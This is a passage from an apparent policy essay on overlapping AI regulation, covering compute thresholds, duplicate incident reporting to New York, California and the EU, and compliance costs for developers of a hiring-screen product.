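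This system meets several triggers without following the sequence of filter, test and incident. Nobody examines the chatbot in response to the disparity or rechecks the compute count in response to the injury. A simple link between triggers would help. For example, a serious injury could require the developer to test the model, whatever its size, and report the results.

### What the layers cost

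The firm has to answer at least five questions about coverage before its first sale, and answering them does not make the product safer. It must count its compute by the EU's method, check the American thresholds, classify the hiring screen, prepare documents for Colorado, and work out what its New York customers will need for their audits. A company with $300 million in revenue can afford the lawyers, but a ten-person start-up selling the same hiring screen would face many of the same questions.

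Doubt about whether a law applies can also distort a company's precautions, as doubt about a court's standard did in Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's model. The company might carry out every systemic-risk duty to be safe, or decide that its AI model is under the threshold and carry out none.

Large developers mostly face duplicate requirements. If someone stole a frontier model and used it to injure people, the developer could have to report to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days, and to the EU on a different schedule. California's law allows the state to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, which would remove one duplicate report without weakening the requirements. Developers can also reuse much of the evidence. The EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so a developer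 that has complied with the EU rules should already have much of the evidence the states require.

Duplicate reports seem a fairly minor drawback when the alternative is that nobody reports, as happened after the Hugging Face break-in. Duplicate audits are harder to justify because they occupy scarce experts who could be examining something else.

Using the same definition everywhere would cut costs further, and American lawmakers have largely done so. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft preceding the FRONTIER Act mostly shared the state laws' definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer then has to count a model's training operations only once. But laws that share a threshold also share its gaps, so a capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside all of them. The EU's lower threshold would still cover that model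 if its developer offered it in Europe.
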